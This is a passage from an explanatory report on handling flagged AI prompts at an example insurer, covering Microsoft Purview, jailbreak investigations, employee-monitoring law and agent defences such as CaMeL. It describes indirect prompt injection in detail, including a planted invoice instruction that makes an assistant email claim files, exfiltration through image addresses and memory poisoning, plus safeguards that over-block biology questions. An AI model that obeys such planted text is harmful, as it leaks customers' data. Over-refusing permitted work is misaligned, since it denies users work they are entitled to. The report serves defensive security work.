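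Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The company says it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This follows the threshold rule for cases where a miss would do very great harm. The safeguards also made the model much less useful to users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards active. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% by August.

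Even a restriction on very few prompts can anger the people it affects. Anthropic expected its limits on using Fable 5 for frontier AI development to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make these safeguards visible to users. The company also warned that users might get more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

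Employees who find the approved assistant too restrictive can use another one. If the assistant refuses to summarise a suspicious claim, a handler can paste the file into a personal chatbot. Gomez (2026), in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, a report from the security vendor Akamai, finds that nearly half of workplace AI conversations take place on personal accounts. This suggests that an alternative is usually available, but not that blocking drove people to it. Many may prefer a tool they already know, and Akamai sells products to control such use.

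The insurer should include that risk in the cost of a false alarm. If one false alarm in 100 led to such a leak, and each leak cost $1,000, the average false alarm would cost $10 more. The payment agent's threshold would rise from 0.2% to 1.2%, still below the 3% chance that a PIGuard flag is a real attack.

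## What happens after a prompt or answer is flagged?

When a detector flags a prompt, the company can do anything from logging the event to locking an account. The right response depends on how likely the flag is to be correct and how much harm a real attack could do. It also depends on who wrote the suspicious text, since the person named in the alert may not have written it.

### Seven responses

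| Response | When it fits | Example at the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Weak evidence and little harm, or a new rule on trial | A customer asks the chatbot to talk like a pirate | It stops nothing |
| Warn, but allow an override | Fair evidence, and a user who probably means well | A claims handler pastes a number that looks like a credit card | A determined user clicks through |
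| Redact | The software can tell exactly what to remove | A request for a summary includes a customer's account number | A jailbreak rarely has one part to remove |
| Block the prompt | Strong evidence, or very serious harm | A visitor asks for help faking a burglary | Honest users lose an answer they needed |
| Withhold the answer | A harmless question draws a bad answer | The chatbot promises a refund after 20 days | The customer has to wait for a person |
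| Suspend the session | Repeated attempts, or an agent that may be following planted instructions | The assistant starts emailing claim files to a stranger | Legitimate work stops too |
| Send to a reviewer | Unclear evidence, and harm that can wait | An employee seems to have tried a jailbreak | It is slow, and somebody reads private text |

Logging a harmless prompt does the user no harm, so a company can log prompts on very weak evidence. Suspending a claims handler's account for an afternoon is much more disruptive, and would be hard to justify at the 3% precision of the earlier PIGuard example.

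A warning about a planted instruction needs to name the document that contained it, because the user didn't write the instruction and may not know what the warning refers to.

The wording of a refusal also affects what the user does next. When DLP rules block a request in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft tells the user that it contains sensitive information the organisation has blocked. An honest handler can then delete the card number and try again. The same detail would help someone refine a jailbreak, so the insurer's public chatbot might do better to give a vague refusal and the helpline's number. But staff may mistake a vague refusal for a glitch and keep trying. While the Copilot feature was in preview, Microsoft warned that the message in Word, Excel and PowerPoint might not make clear that company policy had caused the block.

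### What Microsoft Purview can prevent

Microsoft Purview is a suite that combines DLP with tools for auditing and investigating what staff do. Microsoft sorts the AI applications it covers into three groups:

- **Copilot experiences and agents:** Microsoft's own assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and agents built in Copilot Studio.
- **Enterprise AI apps:** applications that the company has connected to Purview, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise or a chatbot built on Microsoft Foundry.
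- **Other AI apps:** services that Purview detects through staff's browser activity, such as the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

For public chatbots, the main preventive tool is a rule on company-managed computers. If an employee tries to paste credit card numbers into ChatGPT, the rule can block the paste or show a warning that the employee can override.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a data loss prevention (DLP) rule can block a prompt that contains sensitive information, let Copilot answer from company documents but not search the web, or keep files and emails with a chosen sensitivity label out of the answer. A labelled file may still appear in the answer's citations, but Copilot doesn't use its content.

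These rules check only the text that a user types, so they won't scan a spreadsheet of card numbers that a handler uploads with a question. A change to a rule can take four hours to reach Copilot, which is a long time during an incident. Microsoft's default policy for sensitive prompts starts in simulation mode, so an insurer that never changes the setting will record leaks without blocking them.

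The DLP rules also don't check for jailbreaks, for which Copilot has separate protection. Nakibly (2025) explains in *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* that Copilot blocks a malicious prompt from the user but ignores a malicious instruction it detects in a retrieved document. This difference is sensible, because otherwise the user's whole request would be refused over text somebody else wrote.

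### What Purview only reports

Most of Purview's other tools work after the conversation.

| Tool | What it does | Can it stop the prompt or answer? |
|---|---|---|
| DLP rules on devices | Warn about or block text going to public chatbots | Yes, if the rule blocks or the user heeds the warning |
| DLP rules in Copilot | Refuse prompts, stop web searches, leave out labelled files | Yes, once enforced |
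| Communication Compliance | Sends matching prompts and answers to a reviewer | No |
| Insider Risk Management | Adds risky activity to an employee's risk score | No, but the score can tighten later rules |
| Audit | Records who used the AI, when, and which files it opened | No |
| Retention and eDiscovery | Keep, delete, find and export conversations | No |

Microsoft's Communication Compliance began as a tool for finding harassment and breaches of financial rules in staff messages. It now includes the Prompt Shields classifier, which Microsoft says can detect both direct and indirect injection. The tool lists a flagged prompt and a flagged answer as separate items. According to Microsoft's *Detect and manage risky interactions in AI apps*, a reviewer can then notify the user, escalate the case, resolve it, mark it as misclassified or open a legal case.

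Insider Risk Management looks for patterns in one person's behaviour. Its "Risky AI usage" template covers visits to AI websites and sensitive information in prompts and answers, and can also cover prompt injection attempts. The template requires a browser extension on employees' devices. The resulting score feeds Adaptive Protection, which adjusts other controls to each employee's risk level, so a flagged prompt can lead to a later one being blocked. Microsoft gives the example of blocking low-risk users only from submitting the most sensitive material, such as merger plans.

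Microsoft leaves alerts from Copilot's DLP rules out of one of the score's indicators, the count of serious DLP alerts. If Copilot refused a handler's prompts all week because they contained card numbers, that count would stay at zero, though other indicators might still pick up the activity.

Purview's audit log records each interaction with Copilot and the files involved. For legal search (eDiscovery), Purview stores the text of prompts and answers in the user's mailbox, where the company can find it, protect it from deletion and export it as evidence for use in court.

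Security alerts also take time to arrive. *Control 1.21 — Portal Walkthrough*, judeper's practitioner's guide for financial firms, lists Prompt Shields as able to block in line. It lists Microsoft Defender's alerts about Copilot as arriving seconds to minutes later and blocking nothing by themselves, and an agent can send many emails in a few minutes.

### An employee appears to have tried a jailbreak

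Suppose the insurer's security team gets an alert that an employee tried to jailbreak Copilot. Copilot refused, so the team has time to investigate. Microsoft published a playbook for such cases in June 2026. TechInformed reports that the playbook treats a jailbreak flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack.

Microsoft (2026) advises investigators to establish who used the AI and when, then what it opened, and to interpret the alert in that context. In this case, the audit log shows four prompts in ten minutes from one account. Two of them are marked in the JailbreakDetected field, which Microsoft uses for suspected jailbreaks. Copilot opened a set of training slides but no customer files, and the sign-in came from the employee's usual laptop.

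The log identifies only the account, so the sign-in details can help show whether someone else was using it. Nakibly describes Defender alerts that combine injection attempts with other warning signs, such as a risky internet address. If the prompts had come from an unfamiliar address at 3 a.m., the team should have suspected a stolen password, ended the session and reset the password before questioning the employee about jailbreaks.

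The log doesn't contain the employee's words. Microsoft's general documentation describes prompts and answers as captured in the audit log, but the playbook, as TechInformed quotes it, is clearer: "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." Someone with the right permission has to look up the text in another Purview tool. The insurer could reasonably leave a single refused prompt unread, but when there are two flags, it asks one authorised reviewer to read the text.

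The employee turns out to train new fraud investigators. The flagged prompt asked Copilot to play a fraudster who ignores every rule, for a practice phone call. When Copilot refused, the trainer reworded the request and tried again. The reviewer marks both prompts as misclassified and closes the case. The insurer should check that the alert hasn't affected the trainer's risk score, and keep the prompts as harmless examples for testing its detector.

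If the text had shown repeated attempts to extract a colleague's medical claim, the reviewer would have escalated the case, and the insurer would have asked the employee for an explanation before deciding on discipline. Counting attempts can't distinguish that case from the trainer's. In an example severity scale, judeper puts three or more jailbreak attempts in the second-highest level, which the trainer would have reached with one more rewording. A high count is a good reason to review a case sooner, but it is weak evidence that the employee did something wrong.

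### An employee is the victim of a planted email

On Wednesday a claims handler asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message has the garage's invoice attached, but this time the hidden text is an instruction for any AI reading it to collect recent claims and email them to an outside address. The assistant opens 12 claim files and sends a message before the security team gets an alert.

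The audit log can show that a suspected planted instruction was in the email, not in the handler's prompt. Microsoft records such instructions in a separate field, XPIADetected, attached to the file or email that the AI read. (XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's term for indirect injection.) An insurer should still test whether its alerts cover email, because the Defender alerts that Nakibly described in 2025 covered planted instructions in SharePoint files.

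The team should work quickly, in roughly this order:

1. **Stop the assistant.** The team suspends the session and revokes the access that the attack used. If the assistant is an agent with its own credentials, Microsoft includes revoking them among the containment steps. Resetting the handler's password alone might leave the agent running.
2. **Remove the email.** The garage may have sent the invoice to several people, so the team searches every mailbox and quarantines all the copies. This includes shared mailboxes, which Copilot can read on behalf of anyone with access to them. The team keeps one copy as evidence.
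3. **Find out what left the company.** The log lists the 12 files that the assistant opened, but not which details it put in the message. The team has to read the outgoing email as well.
4. **Limit the damage.** The team blocks the outside address, cancels any file-sharing links in the message and replaces any passwords it contained.
5. **Tell the people affected.** Under EU law, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It may also have to tell the customers.

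judeper's scale puts an injection that makes an agent send mail in the highest level, with one hour to acknowledge the incident and four hours to contain it.

The handler did nothing wrong, because the assistant is meant to summarise mail and the instruction was invisible. Microsoft (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a milder example, writing that a finance analyst "has done nothing unsafe." The analyst follows a link to a real news article and asks an AI tool to summarise it. An attacker has added text to the end of the link telling the AI to make the summary highly negative, and the tool includes the whole link in its prompt.

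Blaming the handler would also make the insurer less safe. A warning from the manager wouldn't remove the invoice from anyone else's mailbox, and colleagues who heard about it might hesitate to report a strange summary. A hurried investigator could easily blame the handler because the email went out under the handler's name. Suspending the handler's session is still right while the attack is under way, if the team explains why and doesn't treat it as a punishment.

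Purview could make the same mistake automatically. Communication Compliance detects both direct and indirect injection, and it can pass prompt injection signals to Insider Risk Management. Unless the insurer separates direct from indirect injection, the planted email could raise the handler's risk score, and Adaptive Protection could then restrict the handler, who is the victim. The insurer should test this by planting a harmless instruction and seeing whose score changes.

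Two newer Microsoft controls might have stopped the email earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a filter that quarantines such messages as high-confidence phishing before they reach a mailbox. The filter was in preview in July, and Microsoft planned a general release in early September for customers on a higher-priced plan. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a rule that stops Copilot from using any email from outside the company in its answers. The rule also applies to messages that have already arrived, so the insurer could switch it on during an attack. It would suit a claims department badly as a permanent setting, because most of the email that handlers want to summarise comes from customers and garages.

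### Is this surveillance?

The trainer's case ended well, but a colleague still read what the trainer had typed to an assistant. Employees may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't put in an email. They might ask how to word a complaint about their manager, or whether a symptom sounds serious. Communication Compliance can send such conversations to a reviewer, and Microsoft suggests that a company new to AI might review every interaction for a while. Another Insider Risk Management template imports poor performance reviews and starts scoring employees who receive one. This is surveillance in the ordinary sense of the word, and the insurer has to show that it is a proportionate response to a real risk.

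Stored conversations are also a target. On February 28, 2026, an AI agent run by CodeWall, a security startup, used a SQL injection to break into the database behind Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the breach exposed 46.5 million messages, all in plain text, on subjects such as strategy and mergers. The attack took two hours and $20 of computing, according to The Stack. McKinsey fixed the flaws within hours and, according to Traefik, found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. The case shows how much a thief could learn from one company's prompts, but it doesn't prove that monitoring created the risk, because a chatbot may keep messages simply so that users can return to them.

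By default, Purview shows reviewers a pseudonym instead of the employee's name. This helps against casual curiosity and some kinds of bias. But reviewers see the full text of the message, and a prompt that begins "I run the Leeds claims team" identifies its author. An investigation that leads to action also has to reveal the name eventually.

Restricted access is a stronger protection. Microsoft requires a special role to read prompts and answers in its AI activity reports, and the role for managing Copilot's DLP rules doesn't include that right. Access can still spread unintentionally. If an administrator creates a Communication Compliance policy from within Insider Risk Management, Purview automatically makes everyone with the Insider Risk Investigators role a reviewer. The insurer should check the list of reviewers by hand, and have someone outside the security team check who has read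 which prompts and answers.

Keeping records for only a short time limits how much a thief can steal and how far back a curious manager can look. But if nobody notices an attack for months, the evidence may be gone by then. Records may also be kept longer than a deletion rule specifies, because when several retention rules or legal holds apply, Purview keeps the data for the longest period. For example, a 30-day rule won't delete an employee's data on schedule if their mailbox is on hold for a lawsuit.

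The least intrusive choice is often to block more automatically so that reviewers read fewer prompts. A rule that blocks a card number and records only that it did so protects the customer without showing anyone the rest of the prompt. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way because a reviewer may need to read the text to judge them, but the insurer can still keep the text of flagged prompts only.

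### What EU law requires of employers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers any prompt that the insurer can link to an employee, even if a pseudonym replaces the employee's name. The insurer needs a legal basis for monitoring, and consent is rarely valid because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Companies usually rely instead on their legitimate interest in security, which they have to weigh against employees' privacy. They must tell staff what they monitor and why, collect only the data they need for that purpose, and delete it when they no longer need it. They usually also have to complete a written impact assessment before they start monitoring staff systematically.

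The GDPR also restricts important decisions that software makes alone, so the insurer can't dismiss someone automatically because of a risk score. Member states can add workplace rules. In Germany, for example, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor employees' behaviour.

The EU has been revising the GDPR and the AI Act in separate packages. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reported on July 1 that the GDPR changes were still in the legislative process and that disagreement over their content had delayed a vote planned for June 29. An employer needs to check that a proposed relaxation has become law before relying on it.

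The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and the changes took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The main duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that for employment they now start on December 2, 2027.

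Whether the insurer's monitoring is high-risk probably depends on what the insurer does with the results. A risk score for each employee is much closer to the definition of high-risk than a filter that blocks a jailbreak and keeps no record of the employee, which is hard to describe as evaluating anyone. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* lists tools that monitor behaviour among the Commission's examples of high-risk systems. The Act exempts some lower-risk systems but not those that profile people, and Faegre Drinker (2026) names monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scoring as affected. These readings are based on draft guidelines, which could change.

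If the scoring is high-risk, from December 2027 the insurer will have to inform workers and their representatives before using it, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the system's own logs for at least six months. The logging duty doesn't require the insurer to keep every prompt.

Some duties already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical and safety reasons. The Commission interprets the ban as covering biometric data such as faces and voices, so it probably doesn't apply to Purview's text classifiers, one of which looks for signs of "emotional outbursts". Employers must also train staff in using AI, but the July amendment weakened this duty. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* explains that employers must now help staff improve their AI skills, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level. European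 trade unions objected to the change. Training would also help the insurer, since a handler who has heard of planted instructions is more likely to report an odd summary.

### The United States

US employers have much more freedom. Federal law generally lets a company monitor communications on its own systems if it has a business reason or employees' consent, and there is no federal equivalent of the GDPR for staff data. State laws differ. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees of larger companies some rights over their data, including the right to see it.

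Financial regulation can push American firms to monitor more. Brokerages must supervise staff communications and keep many business records for at least three years, which could affect an insurer that sells investments through its own brokerage. judeper's *Control 2.10* recommends monitoring Copilot for advisers who gather client data before leaving the firm. judeper's *Control 3.1* warns that Purview keeps Copilot audit records for only 180 days by default, so firms that need them for longer must set their own retention policy. A brokerage could break US rules by deleting a record after six months, although an insurer in the EU might have to justify keeping the same record that long.

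## What protects a company when detection fails?

If no detector flags the garage's invoice, nobody at the insurer suspends the session or searches the mailboxes, and the assistant can do whatever its permissions allow. OWASP's 2026 list, as quoted by Invicti, tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." According to Infosecurity Magazine, it advises them to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's boundary between instructions and data, and to limit both what the model may do and where its output may go.

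### Why a complete fix is hard

Parameterised queries solved SQL injection without requiring anyone to get better at recognising malicious input. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* why that solution doesn't transfer to prompt injection. Parameterised queries work because SQL has a formal grammar, and English has nothing equivalent. "Forward the file" can be an order, a quotation or a line in a novel, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

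David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority for them. The garage can't open claim files itself, but it could trick the assistant into opening them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so a company can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

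Tests with attackers who adapt support this view. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to let almost no attacks succeed. Attackers who knew how each defence worked got past most of them, including Prompt Guard and Model Armor, more than 90% of the time. Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly, as a garage could by sending many invoices. In coding tests against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, they succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

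### Narrow permissions

OWASP advises developers to give an agent fewer tools, fewer functions within each tool and narrower permissions. The insurer's assistant could be limited to opening claims assigned to the handler using it, drafting emails without sending them, and adding notes to a claim without changing the bank details. The garage's hidden text could still contain a request for every claim in the company, but the assistant could not open most of them, however the request was worded.

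Ray distinguishes rules that software can enforce exactly from rules that require judgment. A daily cap on payments to one recipient needs only a running total, and a ban on sending anything after a user withdraws access needs only a record of the withdrawal. "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" is harder to enforce because a fallible detector has to decide what counts as personal data. The insurer could instead ban all email to unapproved recipients, a cruder rule that software can enforce exactly.

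Limits also have to apply before the action. If somebody must confirm each payment only after it is made, the money has already gone by the time anyone notices a missing confirmation.

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. If the rule were applied literally, the assistant would lose access to the claim files whenever it read the garage's invoice. This would prevent the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing the invoice with the claim, which the handler probably wants.

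### A planner that never reads the mail

Dividing the work between two models gets round some of this problem. In a design that Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside text, while a second model reads outside text but has no tools. CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, builds on this idea. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. If a claims handler asked such an assistant to copy the total from the garage's invoice into the claim record, it would go roughly like this:

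1. The planner reads the handler's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, gets the total and enters it in the record.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the invoice.
3. The reader gets the invoice, including the hidden text, and returns a total.
4. The software enters the total in the claim record.

The hidden text can't add a step that emails claim files to a stranger, because the planner finished the program before any model read the invoice. But it can still make the model that reads the invoice return $9,400 instead of $940. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on an extension of CaMeL, notes that separation alone may not stop an attacker from manipulating the data used in a correctly chosen action.

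CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the labels against the company's rules before each tool call. Suppose the handler asks the assistant to send a claim summary to the address in the garage's email, and the hidden text makes the reader return a thief's address. The plan hasn't changed, but the address's label shows that it came from an incoming email, and the summary's label restricts it to the insurer's staff and the customer, so a rule can block the message. The labels can't show whether $940 is the right total, but they do show that the figure came from outside, which is a good reason for somebody to check it.

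The initial labels must also be correct. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems generally treat whatever the user enters as trusted. If the handler pastes the invoice text into the chat, the system treats the hidden instruction as the handler's own.

### Fewer ways out

A thief who gets the assistant to collect data still needs a way to receive it. Email is the obvious route, but Invicti notes that OWASP's list now also covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output. For example, the thief could use hidden text to instruct the assistant to end its summary with an image whose web address contains a claimant's policy number. When the handler's screen loads the image, the thief's server receives the address, including the policy number, even if the handler clicks nothing.

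The insurer can turn off automatic loading and let the assistant contact only approved servers and recipients. These restrictions work even if the model follows the hidden text. They don't help when the thief is an approved recipient, as a garage that regularly repairs cars for the insurer probably is. The insurer could approve recipients separately for each claim, so that the garage gets messages only about cars it has repaired, but one of those messages could still contain another customer's details.

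### Asking a person first

The insurer can also require a handler to approve payments, emails outside the company and other consequential actions. This stops an attack only if the handler notices that something is wrong. The approval screen should show the recipient, amount and attachments directly from the pending action, because a manipulated model could describe them misleadingly.

People stop reading approval requests when nearly all of them are fine (approval fatigue). In the earlier example, 10,000 of the insurer's prompts each day lead to a payment or an outside email, and 50 of those are attacks. If staff spent 15 seconds approving each one, the work would take about 42 hours a day, and they would see 199 legitimate requests for every attack. Suppose that asking for approval only when the recipient or bank account is new leaves 500 requests a day, including 45 of the attacks. The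 work then takes about two hours a day, and about one request in 11 is an attack, so staff have a reason to read them. The other five attacks go through without approval.

Human approval is hard to avoid for some tasks. When a customer emails new bank details, for example, text from outside the company has to determine what goes into the record. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences, because an attacker can deceive the person asked to approve the action.

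### If every detector misses

Suppose the insurer adopts these limits, and the garage's hidden text gets past every detector.

| What the hidden text asks for | What limits the damage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Email claim files to a stranger | Approved recipients, and access to one handler's claims only | The files go to an approved recipient who shouldn't have them |
| Pay the garage twice | A daily cap, and approval of payments | A hurried handler approves the second payment |
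| Send data out in an image's address | No automatic loading, and approved servers only | The insurer has overlooked another route |
| Save an instruction in the assistant's memory | No saving to memory while it reads outside mail | A handler saves the text by hand |
| Say that the insurer has already approved the repair | None of these limits | The handler believes it |

The memory row matters because, as Invicti points out, an instruction saved there can affect every later session that reads it.

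A model can write a false summary without using any tools, so removing its tool permissions would not prevent one. CaMeL was explicitly not designed to prevent this kind of harm, according to Narisetty and colleagues. A groundedness check would probably miss it too, for the reason given earlier. The handler's best protection is to check the insurer's own records for the approval.

Wrong or abusive answers from the customer chatbot get through as well, because it needs no special access to write them.

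### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that, on the AgentDojo benchmark, the original CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. None of the attacks CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens.

That version protected a single agent, but companies increasingly divide work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in each agent separately leaves a gap in protection between them. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, with that instruction still in it, in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated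 the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

One defense, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The software rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. Its developers tested it with five models, each on 949 tasks that contained an attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
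|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Even with no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but these attacks came from a fixed public set. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general resistance, because adaptive attackers in a large competition found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

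On a separate set of 112 tasks about industrial equipment, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. If the insurer used multi-CaMeL with models like these, it might complete about 14 fewer tasks in every 100 to prevent attacks that rarely or never worked in the other test. That seems a poor trade for summarising mail, but a reasonable one for an agent that pays claims, where a single successful attack could cost thousands of dollars.

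The researchers ran these tests without CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. Adding those rules should block more kinds of theft, but would presumably block more ordinary work too.

### Tasks that need a change of plan

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before the contents of the data were known. If an invoice refers to a second attachment, an ordinary agent can open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner allowed for that possibility. This defence against injection can also cause wrong answers, which are harder to spot. When an agent couldn't find data for the dates requested, it sometimes returned data for other dates, and the program continued with the wrong figures.

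In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks hide this drawback, since only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require one and that include helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks.

Detectors did no better. PIGuard, which had raised very few false alarms in BELLS-O, did not reliably distinguish helpful instructions from attacks, and the share of completed tasks fell to nearly zero. Li and colleagues ran this comparison with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A stronger model should write better plans for CaMeL, but it wouldn't help PIGuard recognise helpful instructions.

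Simpler limits can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools and inputs the agent may use. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open model, the share of successful attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically to fool the model that updates Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without Progent, it fell from 56.3% to 28.5%. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on this approach, so they had little reason to exaggerate the drop in completed tasks.

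### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

An insurer that buys a finished assistant can add its own limits only where the vendor lets it. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to make adding such limits easier. OWASP announced the standard in September 2026 as a donation to its AI security project.

OWASP wants agents to be "inspectable, traceable and instrumentable", meaning that a company should be able to see what an agent is and what it can access, find out what it did and why, and control it while it runs. Its standard defines how agent platforms provide "middleware hooks", points where other software can intervene, and how safety policies work through them. This should let a company use the same policy with different agent products.

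01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* lists some of these points, such as when an agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory or starts another agent. At each one, the policy software can allow, deny or modify the action before it reaches the company's systems. If the insurer's assistant supported the standard, the insurer could require approval for every new recipient and keep that rule even after changing vendors.

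The insurer would still have to decide on the rules, and the vendor would have to support the hooks. The standard is also only at version 0.1, which its README, *Agent Control Standard*, describes as a public preview, with sample software left for later versions. Buyers should check which standard a product supports, because Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.

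### Do detectors create false confidence?

Critics think companies rely too much on detectors. They worry that a company with a detector will feel safe enough to give its assistant powers it shouldn't have, and they think spending the money on removing those powers would do more good. Michael Bargury, a co-creator of the Agent Control Standard, told 01net that "Governance cannot rely on soft guardrails or wishful system prompts". David C advises companies to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Bargury co-founded the security vendor Zenity and has an interest in the argument, but the tests with adaptive attackers are good evidence for it.

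There are also strong reasons to keep detectors, some of them from the same critics. Narisetty and colleagues accept detectors as one layer of defence because some stop attacks that haven't been adapted to evade them. Many of the instructions planted on public web pages are crude, so even an imperfect detector can be useful. Logs can help too. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, including failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failures could reveal the attack early.

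Some limits, such as a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, need a detector to work. Microsoft's specification therefore lets classifiers and data loss prevention (DLP) services supply evidence to the software that enforces the rules. Permissions also can't prevent toxic or false text, so without a detector, either a person reads the text or it goes unchecked.

Running PIGuard costs the insurer very little, as the earlier figures show. Reviewing its flags costs far more, but so might strict limits, which prevent employees from completing some tasks. This weakens the argument about money. A more serious concern is that false confidence in detectors may lead companies to grant wider permissions, although nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

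The insurer can check whether it relies too much on its detectors by switching them off in a test copy of the mail assistant, sending it the garage's invoice, and recording every file it opens and every message it tries to send. If the result would be unacceptable in live use, the assistant has too many permissions, however well its detector scored. The insurer would learn much less from running this test on the customer chatbot, which can't change anything, so most of the effort there should go into checking its answers.
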